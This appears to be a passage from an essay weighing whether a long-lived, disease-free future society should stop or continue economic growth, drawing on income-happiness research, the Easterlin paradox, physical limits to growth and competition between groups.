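Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had earlier found that a fourfold difference in income affected people's feelings about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. If that pattern held at every income, curing a headache would improve someone's day more than making them 64 times richer (own calculation). A society that has cured every disease may already have most of the emotional benefit that money could bring.

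Kahneman and Deaton had reported that happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000 a year, whereas Killingsworth had found no such limit. Kahneman and Killingsworth worked with Barbara Mellers on the 2023 study to settle the dispute. They concluded that happiness levels off at about $100,000 only for the least happy 15 to 20% of people, perhaps because money can't relieve heartbreak or bereavement. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster with income above $100,000 than below it.

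Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, doubts even this limited levelling off. The researchers had taken the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it, and when Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, the evidence for a threshold was weak. There was little data above $200,000. The logarithmic pattern seems fairly solid, since *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (2025) also found it using algorithms that could fit any shape.

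Very rich people are more satisfied still. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two wealthy groups, one of 49 people and one of 2,129. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), the wealthy averaged between 5.5 and 6 on a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, compared with about 4.6 for people earning $100,000 and just over 4 for those earning $15,000 to $30,000. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* cautions that the study doesn't show that money caused the difference, and that nobody asked the wealthy groups how they felt from moment to moment.

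### When everyone gets richer at once

Billionaires may be satisfied partly because they are richer than other people, and growth can't give everyone that advantage. To learn how growth affects satisfaction, we have to follow whole countries over time.

*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) argues that growth does very little for happiness in the long run. Richer countries are happier at any given time, but countries that grow faster over decades don't seem to become happier faster. Nigeria's output per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell. One explanation is that people compare themselves with others, who are getting richer too. Another is that they get used to what they have.

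In the study O'Connor relies on most, even the largest estimate implies that one extra percentage point of growth a year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point on a ten-point scale. That would be a large gain for the added wealth, since a century of such growth would make a country only 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been (own calculation). But the estimates for rich and poor countries were both statistically insignificant, so the true effect could be zero.

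By contrast, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026) conclude in *Economic development and emotional well-being* that life satisfaction reliably rises with national income over time, based on a review of several large studies, although the size of the effect over the very long run remains in dispute. They also note that earlier studies found a much weaker link between income and people's daily emotions, perhaps because those studies used crude yes-or-no questions. For rich countries, which are most like the running example, IZA World of Labor's *Does becoming richer make people happier?* reports no significant correlation between growth in income and growth in happiness from 2009 to 2019.

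Crawford concedes in a footnote that reported wellbeing seems to have stayed fairly level for two centuries, judging by the emotional tone of millions of old books. Someone who cares only about how happy people feel might conclude that growth achieved little except longer lives. Crawford can reply that people rate their lives against what they know, so a person in 1800 could feel content and still be missing a great deal. He might add that he doesn't need surveys to decide that anaesthetics were an improvement, and few people would disagree. The dispute about growth is therefore partly about whether people's lives can improve without making them feel happier.

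Suppose we do judge wellbeing by feelings, and people in the running example average 70 points out of 100. If the logarithmic pattern continued and reflected a real effect of money, becoming 280 times richer would add about ten points. If every point above zero is worth having, people in the running example would have 70/80, or 88%, of the richer society's wellbeing. If a moment at 50 points is neither good nor bad, the share falls to 20/30, or 67% (own calculations, with an invented starting score). So if growth only made people richer, stopping it would leave a mostly-great future that fell somewhat short of near-best.

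### Growth has to end

At 2% a year, output would grow about a trillionfold over one 1,400-year life. If every doubling still added 1.2 points of happiness, someone who started life with a score of 70 would exceed the maximum score before age 900 (own calculations). Either doublings would have to start adding less happiness, or people would need a new scale.

The last row of the table comes from Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021), which extends the same growth to 8,200 years. The economy would then be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) collects physicists' calculations of other limits that growth would reach even sooner.

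| What grows | Growth rate | Limit | Years until growth reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Doubles every 2 years | The best possible one-kilogram computer | 250 |
| Computing | Doubles every 2 years | All the computing any civilisation could do | Under 600 |
| Energy use | 2.3% a year | Solar panels covering all of Earth, oceans included | 400 |
| Energy use | 2.3% a year | The Sun's entire output | 1,350 |
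| Energy use | 2.3% a year | The output of every star in the Milky Way | 2,500 |
| Output | 2% a year | Several of today's world economies per atom in the galaxy | 8,200 |

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could collect the energy of all its stars within 2,500 years. If a society stayed on Earth, its energy use would reach the limit of available solar energy after 400 years of such growth, less than a third of an average life in the running example. Fusion wouldn't help for long, because a planet can only get rid of so much heat.

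An economy can grow for a while without using more materials. The New Atlantis' *Must Growth Doom the Planet?*, a review of a book by the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil, points out that rich countries spend a larger share of their money on services as they grow. The United States is already past its peak use of more than a third of 100 key resources. Perhaps people could keep improving their experiences forever with the same atoms.

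Karnofsky considers continued growth using a deliberately absurd example. Imagine a "perfect year", in which every second is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and suppose that every atom in the galaxy is a person having one. Growth of 2% a year would reach that total in about 9,000 years (own calculation; Karnofsky's figure of 9,150 assumes ten times too many seconds in a year). If growth continued for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times as valuable as a perfect year. Karnofsky thinks people are more likely to work out which experiences are best and then quickly approach the limit of how good life can be.

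Our understanding of physics could be wrong, and earlier predictions of limits often failed. Vinding accepts this, but notes that those predictions were about things like food supplies, where limits are much less certain than those set by the laws of physics. The real limits could also be lower than the estimates. Vinding concludes that any civilisation that lasts will spend nearly all its time growing at a rate close to zero. The growth rate may have peaked already, since the world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and about 3% when Vinding was writing, although advanced AI could reverse that trend.

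A society can improve steadily even with a growth rate near zero. If its annual output rose each year by 2% of today's level, its growth rate would eventually be tiny, but after a billion years it would be 20 million times richer than today (own calculation). Kelly's protopia could therefore last much longer than ordinary economic growth.

### Stopping early or stopping late

If rapid growth has to end, the alternative to the running example is another fairly stable society that stopped growing later, at a higher level. Even 10,000 years of growth would be only 0.001% of a billion years (own calculation), so how good life is afterwards matters most.

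Growth might also end much sooner than that. Karnofsky calculates that an economy doubling every year would reach its limits within about 250 years, and one doubling every month within 20. People in the running example could live through all of this growth and have more than a thousand years left to enjoy the results.

The table compares the running example with a society that stops late. Both have the same population, lifespans and duration, and nothing better is feasible (own calculation, with invented values).

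| What an average year is like after stopping late | Running example's score |
|---|---|
| 5% better, because people are mostly just richer | 0.95 |
| 50% better, because everyone has an excellent mood and memory | 0.67 |
| Ten times as good, because most moments are like today's best | 0.10 |

The income data suggest something like the first two rows, but they come from people with ordinary human brains, so they are almost no evidence of how likely the third row is. Someone who gives the first row a 90% chance and the third a 10% chance should expect a year after stopping late to be 1.9 times as good on average. The running example would then be worth slightly more than half as much as continued growth (own calculation).

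The case for continued growth assumes that growth goes well, but a society that stopped growing early and stayed free to resume would have plenty of time to study the risks first.

### What competition might reward

Growth can shift power towards groups that reinvest more, even if nobody decides that art and leisure are worthless. Suppose two groups start equally rich. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 2% a year. The other spends some of that money on art, leisure and care for the weak, and grows by 1.6%. After 1,400 years, the first group is about 245 times as rich as the second, whose share of all wealth has fallen from half to 0.4% (own calculation, with invented growth rates).

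Agreements can prevent some of these losses. Both sides in an arms race would usually rather spend less on weapons, so both gain from a treaty they can enforce. But a group that wants growth for its own sake has no reason to agree to slow down, because the race already produces growth.

Groups with better values could copy their rivals, reinvest everything now, and enjoy the results once growth was over. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has called the assumption that they can do this "strategy stealing". Over a billion years, they would lose little by waiting, but some groups can't copy everything their rivals do. People who refuse to lie, or to exploit conscious workers, have fewer options than rivals who will do either. People with fragile human bodies also have to use resources to stay alive. And after 5,000 years of competing ruthlessly, a group might no longer want what it had been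 saving for.

Competition also does a lot of good. Shops compete by selling people what they want. Even a civilisation devoted to expansion would need intelligence and some cooperation, and its members might well be conscious and varied. But markets serve those who can pay. If AI systems do nearly all work better than humans, people will have money only if they own something valuable or somebody supports them.

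The running example avoids this race by ending it early. A growing society could instead ban only the most dangerous competitors, such as AI systems that value expansion above everything else, though enforcing even that ban would carry some risk of lock-in. A supporter of growth might prefer this narrow ban to a general one if both could work, since it would at least leave other people free to improve things.

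### Why some people would rather stop

Continued growth could also end human life as we know it. Crawford imagines people connecting their brains to machines, and Karnofsky thinks that enormous growth would mean re-engineering human experience. Someone could believe the resulting beings would be happier than us and still regret that nobody lived as we do now.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar feeling in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He thought people have a reason to keep existing valuable things even when somewhat better replacements are available. A parent wouldn't exchange a child for a slightly happier one, and people may feel the same about a language or a landscape. Cohen didn't think this reason always outweighs other reasons. It is a good reason to turn down a 5% improvement, but a much weaker one to turn down lives ten times as good.

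The argument also supports the running example less than one might expect. A town of 10,000 people with only 130 children would already have lost much of the familiar human life that people want to keep. The argument would become stronger once people had lived this way for thousands of years and come to love it.

A settled society also has practical advantages, especially for people who live a very long time. Their skills stay useful, and their advice to the young stays relevant. If technology transformed working life every 30 years, someone who lived for 1,400 years would have to start again more than 45 times (own calculation; the 30-year interval is invented). Some people would love that, but others would be exhausted after a few restarts and might envy the villagers in the tale of the Peach-Blossom Spring, who have lived in peace for centuries without hearing any news.

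A growing society could set aside land for such villages, whereas the running example has no place for people who want to keep inventing. That is a good reason to prefer growth if the villagers can be left alone. But their neighbours might eventually be a trillion times richer and could take the land whenever they liked.
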